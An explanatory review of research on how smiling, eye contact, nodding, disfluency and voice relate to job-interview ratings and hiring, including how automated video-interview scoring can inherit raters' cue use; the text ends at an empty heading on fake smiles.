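# Nonverbal and Vocal Cues in Job Interviews: What Predicts Hiring Judgements and What Automated Systems Learn from Them

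## What is being measured when an interviewee is judged?

Nonverbal cues in a job interview are whatever an interviewer can see or hear about a candidate apart from the words, such as a smile, a nod, a pause or a tone of voice. Psychologists have studied them for more than seventy years, mostly by showing interviews to judges and asking for scores. *The Impact of Nonverbal Behavior in the Job Interview* (Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast, 2015) reports that employers use interviews more than any other selection method, across countries, jobs and levels, and that recruiters tend to trust their first impressions more than objective tests. Some employers now use software to score recorded interviews. This software usually learns from judgements that people made earlier, so any weakness in those judgements can carry over.

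### Cues and impressions

Researchers usually sort nonverbal cues by channel. Visual cues include smiling, nodding, eye contact and posture. Vocal, or paralinguistic, cues include pitch, loudness, speaking rate and hesitation. Listeners infer more than emotion from prosody, which is the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech. *What is Functional Communication?*, a paper on language disorders, lists confidence and doubt among the things prosody conveys.

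A disfluency is a break in the flow of speech. The 2026 paper *Age-Related Differences in Resting-State Functional Connectivity Predict Specific Patterns of Speech Disfluency* distinguishes five kinds: repetitions, revisions (or repairs), silent pauses, filled pauses such as "um", and stretched sounds. Filler words are sounds and words, such as "um", "uh" and "like", that fill a gap without adding content.

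Suppose an interviewer asks about a missed deadline. The candidate nods, looks down silently for two seconds, and then answers: "I, um, I rang the client on Monday, no, Tuesday, and sooo we agreed a new date." The candidate smiles at the end, and the pitch of the last words rises as if they were a question. The nod, the lowered gaze and the smile are visual cues. The silence, the "um" and the rising pitch are paralinguistic, and the rising pitch is also prosodic. The answer contains all five kinds of disfluency: a silent pause, a filler word, a repeated "I", a repair from Monday to Tuesday and a stretched "so". The rest is verbal content, namely that the client heard about the problem and accepted a new date.

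Disfluency is normal in spontaneous speech. *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition* gives an estimate of about 6 disfluencies per 100 words, excluding silent pauses, or about nine a minute at 150 words a minute. The term suggests a fault, and *Disfluencies in Public and Private Speech* (2025) reports that many linguists object to this because speakers also use such breaks to correct an error or coordinate with a listener.

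Measurements also differ in how much interpretation they need. In *Nonverbal Behavior in Selection Interviews*, Tescari and Bangerter (2024) separate micro cues, which an observer can count or time, from judgements of the whole person, which they call macro impressions and this report calls overall impressions. In the example, one smile and a two-second pause are micro cues, while "nervous" and "honest" are overall impressions. Two observers can agree that the candidate smiled once and still disagree about whether the candidate is honest.

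### Ratings, offers and performance on the job

Studies of interviews measure at least three different outcomes, and findings about one do not transfer automatically to the others.

A hireability rating is a judge's score for how strongly a candidate should be hired, often on a scale from 1 to 10. The rating need not lead to an actual hiring decision. Many studies use a similar measure, a rating of interview performance. In Tescari and Bangerter's study, for instance, human resource professionals scored each candidate on four competencies and on whether they would hire the person, and the researchers averaged the answers.

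A job offer depends partly on matters outside the interview, such as the number of vacancies and the strength of the other applicants. If there is one vacancy, a candidate whose smiling raises their rating enough to move them from twelfth place to eighth still doesn't get the job. Some studies record a step between the rating and the offer, such as an invitation to a second interview.

Job performance is how well a person does the work once hired, which researchers usually measure by asking a supervisor. It is the outcome employers care about and the hardest to study, because they never see how rejected candidates would have done. An interview score is valid for hiring to the extent that it reflects the ability to do the job. A cue can raise ratings and even lead to a job offer without reflecting that ability.

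### Kinds of interview

*Structured Interviews*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, defines a structured interview as one in which every candidate answers the same questions in the same order, and interviewers score the answers on the same scale with the same standards. It adds that these interviews generally have a panel that must reach a consensus on the scores. An unstructured interview has no preset procedure, so two candidates for the same post may have quite different conversations.

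A mock interview is one with no job at stake. Tescari and Bangerter used recordings of 70 people who had applied for a fictitious position in return for feedback on a personality test and advice on future interviews. Mock interviews let researchers ask everyone the same questions and film them from the same angle. However, they are less realistic, because people may be calmer or try less hard when no real job is on offer.

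In an automated video interview, the candidate answers questions alone in front of a camera, and software scores the recording. These two features are separable, since some employers record candidates this way but have people watch the recordings.

### Reading a correlation

Most results in this field are correlations. A correlation, written r, describes how closely two measurements go together across a group of people. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship.

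Take 100 candidates and suppose that the correlation between smiling and hireability ratings is .30. Split the candidates at the median on each measure, so that 50 count as frequent smilers and 50 as infrequent smilers, and 50 have ratings in the upper half. With a correlation of zero, 25 of the frequent smilers would land in the upper half by chance. With a correlation of .30 about 30 of them do:

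| | Upper half of ratings | Lower half of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 frequent smilers | 30 | 20 |
| 50 infrequent smilers | 20 | 30 |

The share comes from the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which holds when both measurements follow a bell curve. For r = .30 it gives 60%, the figure Karl Wuensch lists in *CL* (2015), a teaching note on effect sizes. Someone who used only smiling to guess whether each candidate was rated in the top or bottom half would be right 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A better-known rule of thumb gives 65%. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, use that rule for outcomes with two categories, such as recovery or no recovery. They explain in a footnote that about 60% is closer when two continuous measures are each split at the median.

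A 60–40 split is a modest edge for any one candidate, but Funder and Ozer count r = .30 as a large effect in psychology, where published effects average about .20. They also warn that values of .40 or more are likely to be gross overestimates that large samples rarely confirm. That warning applies to the pooled figure of .45 for eye contact and interview performance in *Speaking without words*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) of 63 studies.

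A correlation between a cue and a rating also doesn't show what caused the rating. Candidates who smile more may get better ratings because of the smile, or because a friendly interviewer led them both to smile more and to answer better.

### Agreement between raters

If two judges watch the same candidates and give unrelated scores, an employer cannot learn much about the candidates from those scores. Researchers therefore report how closely judges agree, often as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between candidates rather than differences between judges or chance. It approaches 1 when they agree closely.

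Interviewers agree more when interviews are structured. A meta-analysis of 111 studies (Conway, Jako and Goodman, 1995, cited in Judge, Higgins and Cable) found an average reliability of .59 for highly structured individual interviews and .37 for unstructured ones. Agreement is also higher when interviewers see the candidate together. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt and colleagues, 2013) reports a reliability of .74 for interviewers on the same panel and .44 for those who see the candidate separately. Panel members hear the same answers, but a candidate may say different things or have a worse day in a separate interview, and the .44 includes that variation.

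Agreement also depends on what judges have to rate. When Tescari and Bangerter had pairs of observers count or time behaviours, the two sets of measurements correlated between .69 (smiles) and 1.00 (a closed posture). For overall impressions, the intraclass correlations ranged from .76 for "enthusiastic" down to .42 for "anxious" and "honest". The impression figures are for ratings averaged over nine or more judges, which cancels out much of the individual disagreement. By the standard conversion, .42 for nine judges corresponds to only about .07 for one. The judges saw one silent minute of video per candidate, so interviewers in the room may well agree more. Still, one person's impression that a candidate is anxious is weak evidence that another person would think so.

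### The lens model

Judges can agree about a candidate and all be wrong, so researchers use the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model to separate agreement from accuracy. In this model, a candidate has some quality, such as motivation, which may or may not show in a cue. The strength of the link between the quality and the cue is the cue's validity. The judge may or may not rely on the cue, and the strength of that link is the cue's utilization. Accuracy is the correlation between the quality and the judgement, and it tends to be high when judges rely on the cues that the quality produces. Judges can err by overlooking an informative cue or by relying on an uninformative one.

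Gifford, Ng and Wilkinson (1985), in *Nonverbal Cues in the Employment Interview*, applied the model to 34 interviews for a real part-time research assistant post at a Canadian university. An interviewer asked every applicant the same ten questions. Applicants then filled in questionnaires on their motivation, such as whether they would accept unusual hours or low pay, and on their social skill at work. Two observers measured the applicants' behaviour from video. Eighteen judges, all with training and several years' experience in interviewing, watched the tapes with the sound off and rated each applicant's motivation, social skill and hireability from 1 to 10.

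The table shows the size of the main correlations but not their direction. Because there were so few applicants, the researchers treated correlations of about .29 or higher as statistically significant.

| Cue | Self-rated motivation | Judged motivation | Self-rated social skill | Judged social skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent talking | .05 | .52 | .50 | .44 |
| Gestures | .13 | .48 | .32 | .34 |
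| Smiling | .27 | .38 | .01 | .24 |
| Formal dress | .30 | .28 | .31 | .48 |
| Leaning back | .31 | .24 | .19 | .28 |

The cues judges used to assess social skill matched applicants' self-descriptions fairly well. Applicants who described themselves as socially skilled talked longer, gestured more and dressed more formally, and the judges rated applicants who did these things as more socially skilled. The judges also saw motivation in applicants who talked, gestured and smiled a lot, but none of these behaviours was significantly related to the motivation applicants reported. Applicants who called themselves highly motivated tended to dress formally and lean back, but the judges made no significant use of either cue. Accuracy was .29 for social skill and .09 for motivation.

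Those figures are for the judges as a group. The median individual judge reached .10 for social skill and .03 for motivation. Agreement among the judges was still very high, with intraclass correlations of .95 and .97. The judges therefore agreed about applicants' motivation, but their judgements of it were almost unrelated to what the applicants said about themselves.

Gifford and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that judges who could find no valid sign of motivation relied on their impression of social skill instead. Consistent with this, judged motivation and judged social skill correlated at .87, while the applicants' own reports of the two correlated at only .28. Hireability also correlated strongly with both judgements.

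Self-ratings from people who want a job are a doubtful standard for accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge, and the judges watched without sound, so they could not use anything an applicant said. With only 34 applicants, the 95% interval around a correlation of .29 runs from about −.05 to .57, so the gap between .29 and .09 could be due to chance. The mismatch in cues, .52 against .05 for talking time, is harder to attribute to chance. The study includes only one actual job offer. The employer, who had not seen the ratings, hired the applicant with the highest average hireability score.

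Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast describe similar mismatches from their own laboratory. Recruiters inferred agreeableness from eye contact, smiling and fast, fluent speech, but only smiling was associated with applicants' actual agreeableness. Recruiters also took long speaking time as a sign of intelligence, although the more intelligent applicants spoke less. In the same chapter, Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast nonetheless conclude that recruiters judge personality quite well overall, and they cite studies in which judges did so from clips of two minutes or less. Both findings can be true, because a judge who misreads some cues may still be helped by others that nobody measured.

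### From human ratings to a trained model

To build a scoring model, developers typically take recorded interviews that people have already rated and turn each recording into numbers, such as seconds of speech or number of smiles. They then adjust the model until the scores it produces from these numbers come close to the human ratings, which are called training labels.

Some features that help a system predict the labels may be shortcuts, meaning that they have no sound link to the quality the score is supposed to measure. For example, if highly rated candidates happened to sit in brighter rooms, brightness would help predict the rating. A shortcut can also be a proxy, a feature that carries information about another characteristic, as vocal pitch does about a speaker's sex.

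In lens model terms, a system trained on ratings learns how judges use cues, and the labels contain no separate measure of the quality being judged. A model trained on the motivation scores from Gifford's 18 judges would learn to reward talking, gesturing and smiling. It could match the judges closely and still be no better than they were at identifying motivated applicants.

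## How strongly do nonverbal cues relate to interview ratings overall?

Across many studies, nonverbal cues correlate moderately to strongly with interview ratings, with average correlations from about .35 to .60. But in one detailed recent study, none of the nine behaviours counted predicted the ratings, although overall impressions of the same candidates predicted them well. Nearly all of these figures concern ratings, because few researchers have had access to real hiring decisions.

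### Pooled results

*Speaking without words*, a meta-analysis by Michelle Martín-Raugh and colleagues, combines 63 studies with 4,868 participants, or about 77 per study. Professional appearance had the strongest relationship with rated interview performance (.62), followed by eye contact (.45) and head movement (.43).

Facial expression and voice were also related to interview ratings, but less strongly than these three. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Martín-Raugh describes attractive voices as pleasant and varied in loudness, speed and pitch. Stigmatized appearance, which includes port-wine stains, visible tattoos and pregnancy, was the only cue negatively related to ratings.

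Professional appearance depends largely on clothing, which candidates choose before they arrive, so we can learn little from the .62 about how they should behave during the interview. Martín-Raugh suggests that dress influences observers more when they know little else about the person.

Two earlier meta-analyses combined eye contact, smiling, nodding and similar signs of warmth into one category, positive nonverbal behaviour. Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast report average correlations with interview ratings of .40 from the first (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009) and .34 from their own. The three reviews presumably share many studies, so their results are not independent.

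### The correction behind rho

*Speaking without words* gives its results as rho (ρ), not r. In this kind of meta-analysis, rho is an estimate of what the correlation would be if researchers could measure without random error. Raters disagree and observers miscount, and both kinds of error pull observed correlations towards zero. To undo this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

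ρ = r / √(reliability of the cue × reliability of the rating)

Suppose eye contact correlates at .32 with one interviewer's ratings. Observers timed the eye contact almost perfectly, so its reliability is about 1, but the reliability of the ratings is only .50, which is realistic for a single interviewer. The corrected correlation is .32 / √.50, or .45. A rho of .45 can therefore come from studies that all observed lower correlations. The correction also depends on the reliability that researchers assume. If they assumed .25 for the ratings, the same .32 would become .64.

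Rho is useful for estimating how closely a cue is tied to the judgement that interviewers share. But a candidate meets only one or two interviewers, whose ratings are inconsistent, so the uncorrected correlation is a better guide to what the candidate will face. If we split candidates at the median as before, 65 of every 100 who make frequent eye contact would be in the upper half of the ratings using rho (.45), and 60 using the uncorrected correlation (.32).

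The correction adjusts only for random error, not for biases that raters share or for journals' preference for striking results. This is one reason to keep in mind Funder and Ozer's warning about correlations above .40.

### When the relationship is stronger or weaker

Martín-Raugh and colleagues started from dual-process theory, which holds that people decide either quickly and intuitively or slowly and deliberately. They expected interviewers to rely mostly on quick judgements, but expected some kinds of interview to encourage slower ones. If so, nonverbal cues should affect ratings less in those interviews.

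*Speaking without words* reports that the structure, medium and length of the interview made little difference to how strongly nonverbal cues related to ratings. The result for structure is surprising, because structured interviews do make interviewers agree more. Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast describe one study that found a difference. In Tsai, Chen and Chiu (2005), applicants' deliberate use of smiles, nods and eye contact influenced hiring decisions more when interviews were less structured, but the study relied on applicants' own reports of their behaviour. Comparing results across 63 studies also has a weakness, because the structured and unstructured interviews may also have differed in the job, the judges and the cues measured.

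Cues had stronger effects in laboratory experiments than in observational studies, most of which took place in the field. In the SPSP summary, Martín-Raugh suggests that people in simulated interviews may lack the motivation to answer well, which could exaggerate the influence of their manner. Gifford and colleagues had earlier criticized experiments for controlling what applicants said and for using psychology students as judges.

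Holding candidates' words constant can raise the correlation between a cue and ratings even if the cue's effect on the judge stays the same. If smiling contributes 1 unit of variance to the ratings and random disagreement contributes 4, the correlation between smiling and ratings is √(1/5), or .45. If candidates instead give their own answers, as in real interviews, and differences in the quality of those answers add 5 units, the correlation falls to √(1/10), or .32, even though smiling still moves each rating by the same amount.

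Professional appearance and facial expression also had stronger effects in studies with more women than men. Martín-Raugh reads this as a sign that interviewers expect women to be more expressive and friendly. But this compares different studies, and those with mostly female applicants may have involved different jobs, so it doesn't show that the same interviewer would reward a woman's smile more than a man's.

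### Counted behaviours and overall impressions

Tescari and Bangerter provide a useful test of these averages because they measured many cues and impressions in the same 70 mock interviews. The interviews lasted 3 to 20 minutes, and the applicants answered the same questions about past behaviour. Three human resource professionals scored each applicant's performance from the full recording with sound. Other judges watched the silent one-minute clips and counted behaviours or rated overall impressions.

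The table shows how each measure from the clip correlated with interview performance. In a sample of 70, a correlation must reach about .24 in either direction to be statistically significant.

| Overall impression | Correlation | Counted or timed behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | −.64 | Licking lips | −.20 |
| Professional | .56 | Rubbing hands | −.19 |
| Enthusiastic | .42 | Looking down | .18 |
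| Dominant | .40 | Closed posture | −.11 |
| Honest | .32 | Self-touching | −.08 |
| Supportive | .29 | Touching the body | −.08 |
| Attentive | .25 | Smiling | .05 |
| | | Touching the face | −.04 |
| | | Hand gestures | .01 |

All seven impressions passed the threshold, but none of the nine behaviours did. Tescari and Bangerter had predicted that smiling and gesturing would go with better scores, and looking down and self-touching with worse ones. Looking down was instead weakly associated with better scores.

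Judges also rated attractiveness and likability. Applicants whose voices were rated more attractive from the audio alone tended to perform better (.28), but these judges could hear the answers and may have responded to them. Overall physical appearance was only weakly related to performance (.14), and the correlation for likability (.23) fell just short of significance. Applicants with attractive faces tended to score somewhat worse (−.25). With twenty measures in the analysis, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the finding about faces needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

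### Why counts and impressions gave different results

One minute is a short time to count smiles, and applicants averaged only 0.76 smiles in the clip, so many did not smile at all. If smiles come at random moments, chance alone would give the counts a variance equal to their average, 0.76. The actual variance was 0.94. On this rough calculation, only about a fifth of the variation reflects lasting differences between applicants, and the rest depends on which minute the researchers picked. A correlation of .30 between an applicant's usual amount of smiling and the rating would shrink to about .13 in such data, which a study of 70 people would detect only about one time in five.

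The study therefore doesn't show that smiling is irrelevant. The 95% interval around its correlation of .05 runs from about −.19 to .28, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with a strong relationship with smiles counted this way. Clip length is a less convincing explanation for the result on looking down, because applicants looked down about eight times a minute, and by the same calculation roughly half of the variation in those counts would reflect lasting differences between applicants.

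Gifford and colleagues timed behaviour throughout the interview, which seems to help reveal relationships, and found clear correlations between judged motivation and both smiling and gesturing. Their eleven cues together accounted for 62% of the variation in judged motivation. That figure overstates the relationship, because eleven unrelated measures would account for about a third of the variation among 34 people by chance, and because the judges heard no answers and had only visual cues to use. Even so, the time applicants spent looking at the interviewer's face was almost unrelated to judged motivation (.05) and judged social skill (.11). With so few applicants, the true relationship could still be moderate, but these correlations are far below the pooled .45 for eye contact.

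The impressions came from the same minute of the same 70 people as the measured behaviours, so the short clips and small sample can't fully explain why the impressions did so well. A judge who forms an impression can combine posture, facial tension, timing and clothing, including details that nobody thought to count. Averaging over nine or eleven judges also helps. A behaviour may also affect the rating through the impression it creates. In Tescari and Bangerter's data, applicants who smiled more looked more attentive (.44), supportive (.42), honest (.41) and enthusiastic (.38). Looking enthusiastic correlated with performance at .42. If smiling helped only by making people look enthusiastic, we would expect it to correlate with performance at about .38 × .42, or .16, which is too small for this study to detect reliably.

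The seven impressions also overlap heavily, so their correlations with performance are not seven independent findings. Ratings of "supportive" and "enthusiastic", for example, correlated at .85. Tescari and Bangerter suggest that this could be a halo effect, in which a general opinion of a person influences the judgement of each quality. Gifford's judges similarly made little distinction between motivation and social skill. A halo effect among the clip judges cannot by itself explain the link with performance, because different people scored the performance.

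When Tescari and Bangerter grouped their measures statistically, most of the impressions fell into two groups. Communion, or warmth, covered looking supportive, enthusiastic, attentive and honest, as well as smiling. Agency, or assertiveness, covered looking dominant and not looking anxious. Both predicted performance, but agency was the stronger predictor. Sex and work experience accounted for 30% of the variation in performance, and adding communion and agency raised this to 46%.

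Work experience is the most important complication. About half of the applicants were students with less than six months of experience, and the others had worked for more than two years. Experienced applicants performed better (.46) and also looked less anxious (−.53) and more professional (.40). They probably had better examples to talk about, which the human resource professionals could hear, so some of the link between looking calm and scoring well may come from what they said. Controlling for experience with the standard partial correlation formula reduces the correlation for "anxious" from −.64 to about −.53, for "professional" from .56 to about .46, and for "dominant" from .40 to about .26. The correlations for "anxious" and "professional" remain strong, but two broad categories of experience cannot capture every difference in the quality of people's answers.

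Overall impressions appear closely related to interview ratings, even after allowing for experience. Any single behaviour is probably much more weakly related to ratings in ordinary interviews than the pooled figures suggest, and the relationship may often be too small to detect in a sample of 70. Experiments that vary only a candidate's smiling, or research on anxiety in particular, can provide better evidence about causes.

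### Several papers from the same 62 interviews

Many results in this field, including some of the best-known work on automatic scoring, come from a single set of recordings made at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland. According to Nguyen's doctoral thesis (2015), the researchers advertised a part-time job as a research assistant. The job involved persuading people in the street to take part in psychology experiments, and it paid 200 Swiss francs for four hours. Sixty-two people applied and agreed to appear on video. Most were students, and their average age was 24. One doctoral student interviewed them all for about 11 minutes each, asking the same eight questions. Two cameras and an array of microphones recorded both sides of the conversation.

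The "hiring decision" in these papers is a rating that someone gave after watching the video. The job was real, but the researchers offered the work to everyone.

The interviews also have three sets of ratings. A master's student trained in recruitment scored all the interviews from video, and then a student scored them again after looking at the applicants' questionnaires. Later, five human resource professionals scored the interviews, with three of them rating each applicant. Nguyen reports that the first student's hiring scores correlated at .66 with the professionals' scores. Agreement was lower for specific skills, at .35 for communication and .33 for conscientiousness. Two papers can therefore get different results from the same interviews because they use different raters.

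Brosy, Bangerter and Mayor (2016), in *Disfluent Responses to Job Interview Questions and What They Entail*, reanalysed the recordings to study how long applicants waited before answering. They took the data from a project that Frauendorfer and colleagues published in 2014, and they cite another 2014 paper, by Bangerter, Corvalan and Cavin, that used the data to study storytelling. Several parts of Nguyen's thesis were also published as separate papers. A reader could easily mistake the data for two different samples, because Brosy and colleagues list 45 men and 17 women, while Nguyen lists 45 women and 17 men. One of them must have swapped the labels.

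Reusing recordings is sensible because they are expensive to make and can answer different questions. But results from the same recordings cannot confirm one another the way results from new samples could. If the fluent speakers among these 62 people also happened to give unusually good answers, that coincidence would affect every paper's results. Suppose three papers each report a correlation of .40 from the full sample. The 95% interval for 62 people runs from about .17 to .59. Someone who mistook the papers for independent studies would calculate with 186 people and get an interval from .27 to .51, which is far too narrow.

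The papers also share one interviewer and one kind of job that mostly involved talking to strangers. Brosy and colleagues note that the professional recruiters could see applicants' scores for personality, ability, communication and persuasion, so their ratings reflect more than the video. Tescari and Bangerter's 70 mock interviews come from the same university but are a separate set.

### Studies of real hiring decisions

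Few researchers have compared the behaviour of people who got a job with that of people who did not. Gifford and colleagues could name only two studies of actual interviews, by Forbes and Jackson (1980) and Hollandsworth and colleagues (1979). In the Hollandsworth study, only one interviewer judged each applicant and nobody recorded the interviews, so the researchers could not check how reliably they had measured behaviour.

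Forbes and Jackson found that selected applicants made more direct eye contact, smiled more and nodded more than rejected ones, according to Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast. A later field study of graduate interviews (Anderson and Shackleton, 1990) found more eye contact and facial expression among those selected. Parsons and Liden (1984) found that articulation, loudness and pauses predicted hiring decisions even after allowing for information such as schooling and extracurricular activities. These results point in the same direction as the laboratory work and are the best reason to think that the link extends beyond ratings in mock interviews.

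These correlations don't establish that the behaviour got anyone hired. Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast set out three explanations. The first is that applicants who reach the interview often have similar qualifications, so their manner distinguishes them. The second is that eye contact and smiling create a sense of closeness, which makes the interviewer like the applicant. The third, which they call reinforcement, is that the interviewer decides early and becomes friendlier, and the applicant responds by smiling and nodding, so the smiling would be partly a result of the decision.

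The Swiss interviews provide some evidence that interviewers respond differently to strong candidates. Nguyen found that the interviewer nodded more while listening, spoke faster and moved more with applicants who later received high ratings. The interviewer may have been reacting to good answers or helping the applicants give them.

### First impressions beyond the interview

*First Impressions at Work* (Yang, Swider and colleagues, August 2026) pooled 204 samples from 145 studies of how people at work judge someone they have just met. It found that people tend to form one broad evaluation, since ratings of supposedly separate qualities consistently rose and fell together. This fits the overlap among impressions in the interview studies.

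The researchers compared how strongly communication cues, content cues and appearance relate to first impressions. Communication cues include tone of voice, facial expression, gestures and how a person phrases things. Content cues are the substance of what someone says or what is on a résumé. Communication cues had the strongest and most consistent relationship with first impressions, and content cues had the weakest. In HCAMag's *Your looks matter more than your resume, workplace study finds*, co-author Brian Swider says appearance came in between and varied more from study to study, partly because people disagree about what looks good.

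This order differs from the one in *Speaking without words*, where professional appearance came first. The two reviews measure somewhat different things. People can agree more easily on whether a candidate is dressed suitably for an interview than on whether the candidate is good-looking. A first impression also forms within minutes, before a candidate has had much chance to say anything substantial, so the weak results for content cues don't mean that a candidate's answers hardly affect the final rating.

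Swider puts the correlation between first impressions and outcomes such as hiring and performance evaluations at about .5 in the first few minutes and about .3 after a month. The impressions were fairly stable, with a correlation of .51 between the first few minutes and at least a month later. The University of Florida's *First impressions at work drive hiring, promotions* (2026) acknowledges that the analysis cannot show that the impressions caused the outcomes. Someone who is good at the job may also make a good first impression, and a manager who liked a candidate at the start may later give that person a generous evaluation.

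An earlier study by Swider's team (2016) helps explain why structured interviews remain open to such influences. Every candidate answered the same 12 questions in the same order, and interviewers used the same rating scale. Impressions from the small talk beforehand were strongly related to scores on the first few questions but hardly related to scores on the last few. The final score averaged all the questions, so an early advantage still raised it. Swider told HCAMag that this effect moved some candidates near the cut-off into the top 20%, who got a second interview, and moved others out.

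## Does smiling, eye contact or nodding improve a candidate's chances?

In experiments, candidates who look at the interviewer get better ratings than those who look away. Smiling can raise or lower a rating, depending on the kind of smile, the moment and the job. The evidence on nodding alone is too limited to support a conclusion. Nearly all of these results concern ratings or mock hiring decisions.

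To show that a cue causes a better rating, researchers have to change that cue and nothing else about the candidate. This is hard with real people, because someone who tries to smile more may also talk faster or sit differently.

### The same people with and without expression

Renier, Shubham and colleagues got around this problem by generating the videos for *A deepfake-based study on facial expressiveness and social outcomes* (2024). They collected selfies from 159 people at a Swiss and an Indian university, and used software to transfer an actor's filmed head and face movements onto each picture. In the expressive version, the person looks at the camera, nods occasionally and smiles. In the other, the same person looks away and does not nod or smile. Each clip lasts about 12 seconds and shows the person listening to a human resources manager say hello and ask for a self-introduction.

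The researchers recruited 823 adults online, nearly all of them British. Each watched one clip of each kind, almost always of two different people, and rated the person in each clip from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Expressive | Not expressive | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.54 | 2.80 | 0.90 |
| Warmth | 3.56 | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Overall favourable impression | 3.54 | 2.32 | 1.12 |

The effect size d is the average difference between an observer's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1.12 means about 87 in 100 observers gave the expressive person the higher score. Hireability, one part of the overall impression, rose from 2.31 to 3.35.

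These large effects are good evidence that facial behaviour can change a rating. But the experiment changed three cues together, so it can't show which mattered. Renier and colleagues also made versions in which people only looked at the camera, or looked and nodded without smiling, but the paper compares only the two extremes. Few real candidates look away throughout an interviewer's greeting, so differences between ordinary candidates are probably much smaller.

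The method may also have widened the gap. Observers rated the unexpressive clips less realistic (3.08 against 3.41 out of 5) and may have marked those candidates down because the video looked odd. The researchers paid a bonus to roughly a quarter of observers, those whose ratings came closest to the average, which rewarded guessing what others would think. The observers were not chosen for being recruiters, and they did not hear the candidates' answers.

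The smiles were subtle because the software could not produce broad ones without the teeth appearing to pierce the lips. The results therefore apply to a slight smile while listening at the start of an interview.

### Eye contact

In a video interview, the camera usually sits above the interviewer's image, so a candidate who looks at the interviewer's eyes on the screen appears to be looking down. If the candidate looks into the camera instead, they appear to make eye contact but cannot see the interviewer's face properly.

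Shinya, Yamane and colleagues (2024), in *Off-camera gaze decreases evaluation scores in a simulated online job interview*, tested how looking at the screen instead of the camera affects ratings. Twelve Japanese students recorded the same prepared speech twice, first looking at the camera and then at a face on the screen. Thirty-seven full-time employees rated both kinds of video and a sound-only version.

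Candidates got much higher hireability ratings when they looked at the camera than when they looked down at the screen (d = 1.16). Sound-only versions were also rated much higher than videos of candidates looking down (d = 1.28), but there was no clear difference between sound alone and video of candidates looking at the camera (d = 0.09, 95% interval −0.24 to 0.41). In this experiment, looking down lowered ratings, but apparent eye contact did not detectably raise them above those for voice alone. The large gap in Renier's experiment may also be mostly a penalty for looking away.

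The two experiments' effect sizes are not directly comparable, because Shinya's evaluators each rated several candidates, and combining those ratings makes the scores less variable and d larger. All the students also recorded the camera version first, so changes in their delivery between recordings could have affected the result.

In lens model terms, the evaluators relied on a cue with little validity. The students with the lowered gaze were looking at a face, as attentive people do in normal conversation, and lost marks because of the camera's position.

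The job may also affect how much eye contact matters. Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast describe an experiment by Tessler and Sushelsky (1978) in which applicants who avoided eye contact got significantly worse evaluations for a white-collar job but not for a blue-collar one. This is only suggestive, because a significant effect for one job and a non-significant effect for the other do not by themselves prove that the two effects differ.

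### Nodding

Most research examines nodding together with other behaviours. Renier and colleagues cite an earlier study of nodding while listening that found no significant effect. *Speaking without words* found a substantial pooled correlation for head movement, but some of that may come from candidates nodding back at an interviewer who already likes them. An experiment that compared Renier and colleagues' gaze-only version with their gaze-and-nodding version would be more informative.

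### When smiling counts against a candidate

Ruben, Hall and Schmid Mast (2015) found in *Smiling in a job interview* that smiling can hurt an applicant's chances. In a preliminary test, people expected would-be newspaper reporters to be more serious than three other types of applicant. In the first main study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to play the applicant or the interviewer for a reporting job. Applicants who smiled more received worse hiring judgements. Those who smiled less in the middle of the interview than at the start and end did best.

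In the second study, new participants watched clips from these interviews. The researchers told them that the applicants wanted one of four jobs, chosen at random. Participants rated applicants who smiled less as more suitable, especially for jobs that people associate with a serious manner.

The clips were silent, according to an article by Pattani in a student newspaper at Northeastern University, where two of the researchers worked. Pattani lists reporting, managing and data entry as jobs for which smiling was particularly harmful, and teaching, sales and working as a DJ as jobs for which it was less so. The experiment had four conditions, so the researchers may not have tested all six jobs separately.

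The first study randomly assigned roles, but applicants chose how much to smile, and those who smiled a lot may have been more nervous or given weaker answers. The second study provides better evidence about the effect of the job. Different participants saw the same clips with different job labels, so the label must have changed how much smiling counted against an applicant. The study doesn't prove that smiling itself lowered the ratings, because applicants who smiled often may have differed in other visible ways. The clips were silent, so the quality of the answers couldn't affect the ratings directly.

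Ruben told Pattani that smiling throughout an interview can make a person seem less competent or serious. This fits Tescari and Bangerter's finding that looking assertive and calm predicted interview performance better than looking warm. Ruben's co-author Hall warned that never smiling would probably also make a poor impression, and said the result needed testing outside the laboratory.

The finding on timing helps reconcile this work with Renier's generated videos, which show the greeting. In Ruben's study, smiling seemed to do applicants the least harm at that point. A smile could therefore help a candidate during the greeting but hurt them while they describe a serious mistake. However, the timing result comes from mock interviews for a single job, and people may expect more smiling throughout an interview for a sales position.

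In *Smiling behavior in employment interviews*, Schwab and Henry (2005) also found that applicants who smiled more were less likely to be selected. They criticised earlier experiments for scripting what applicants said and telling them to smile either as much as possible or never. In their own study, five business students each interviewed the same seven psychology students, for a total of 35 conversations, with no rules about content or behaviour.

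Schwab and Henry presented this as a first result and did not report how strong the correlation was. The 35 conversations involve only seven applicants, so one cheerful but unsuitable applicant could influence five of them. If we averaged each applicant's results, a correlation would have to reach about .75 in either direction to be statistically significant. The study is too small to establish that smiling hurts, but Ruben's study is not the only one with a negative result.

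An experiment with photographs found a slight advantage for smiling. According to Fortune (2023), almost 300 working professionals rated profiles for a made-up sales manager job, and smiling candidates averaged 5.11 out of 7, compared with 4.99 for those who did not smile. In a second experiment, 146 employers deciding whom to shortlist for a final interview chose smiling faces more often, particularly when they had less time to decide. However, a photograph cannot show whether someone smiles at the right moment.

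### Authentic-looking and fake smiles

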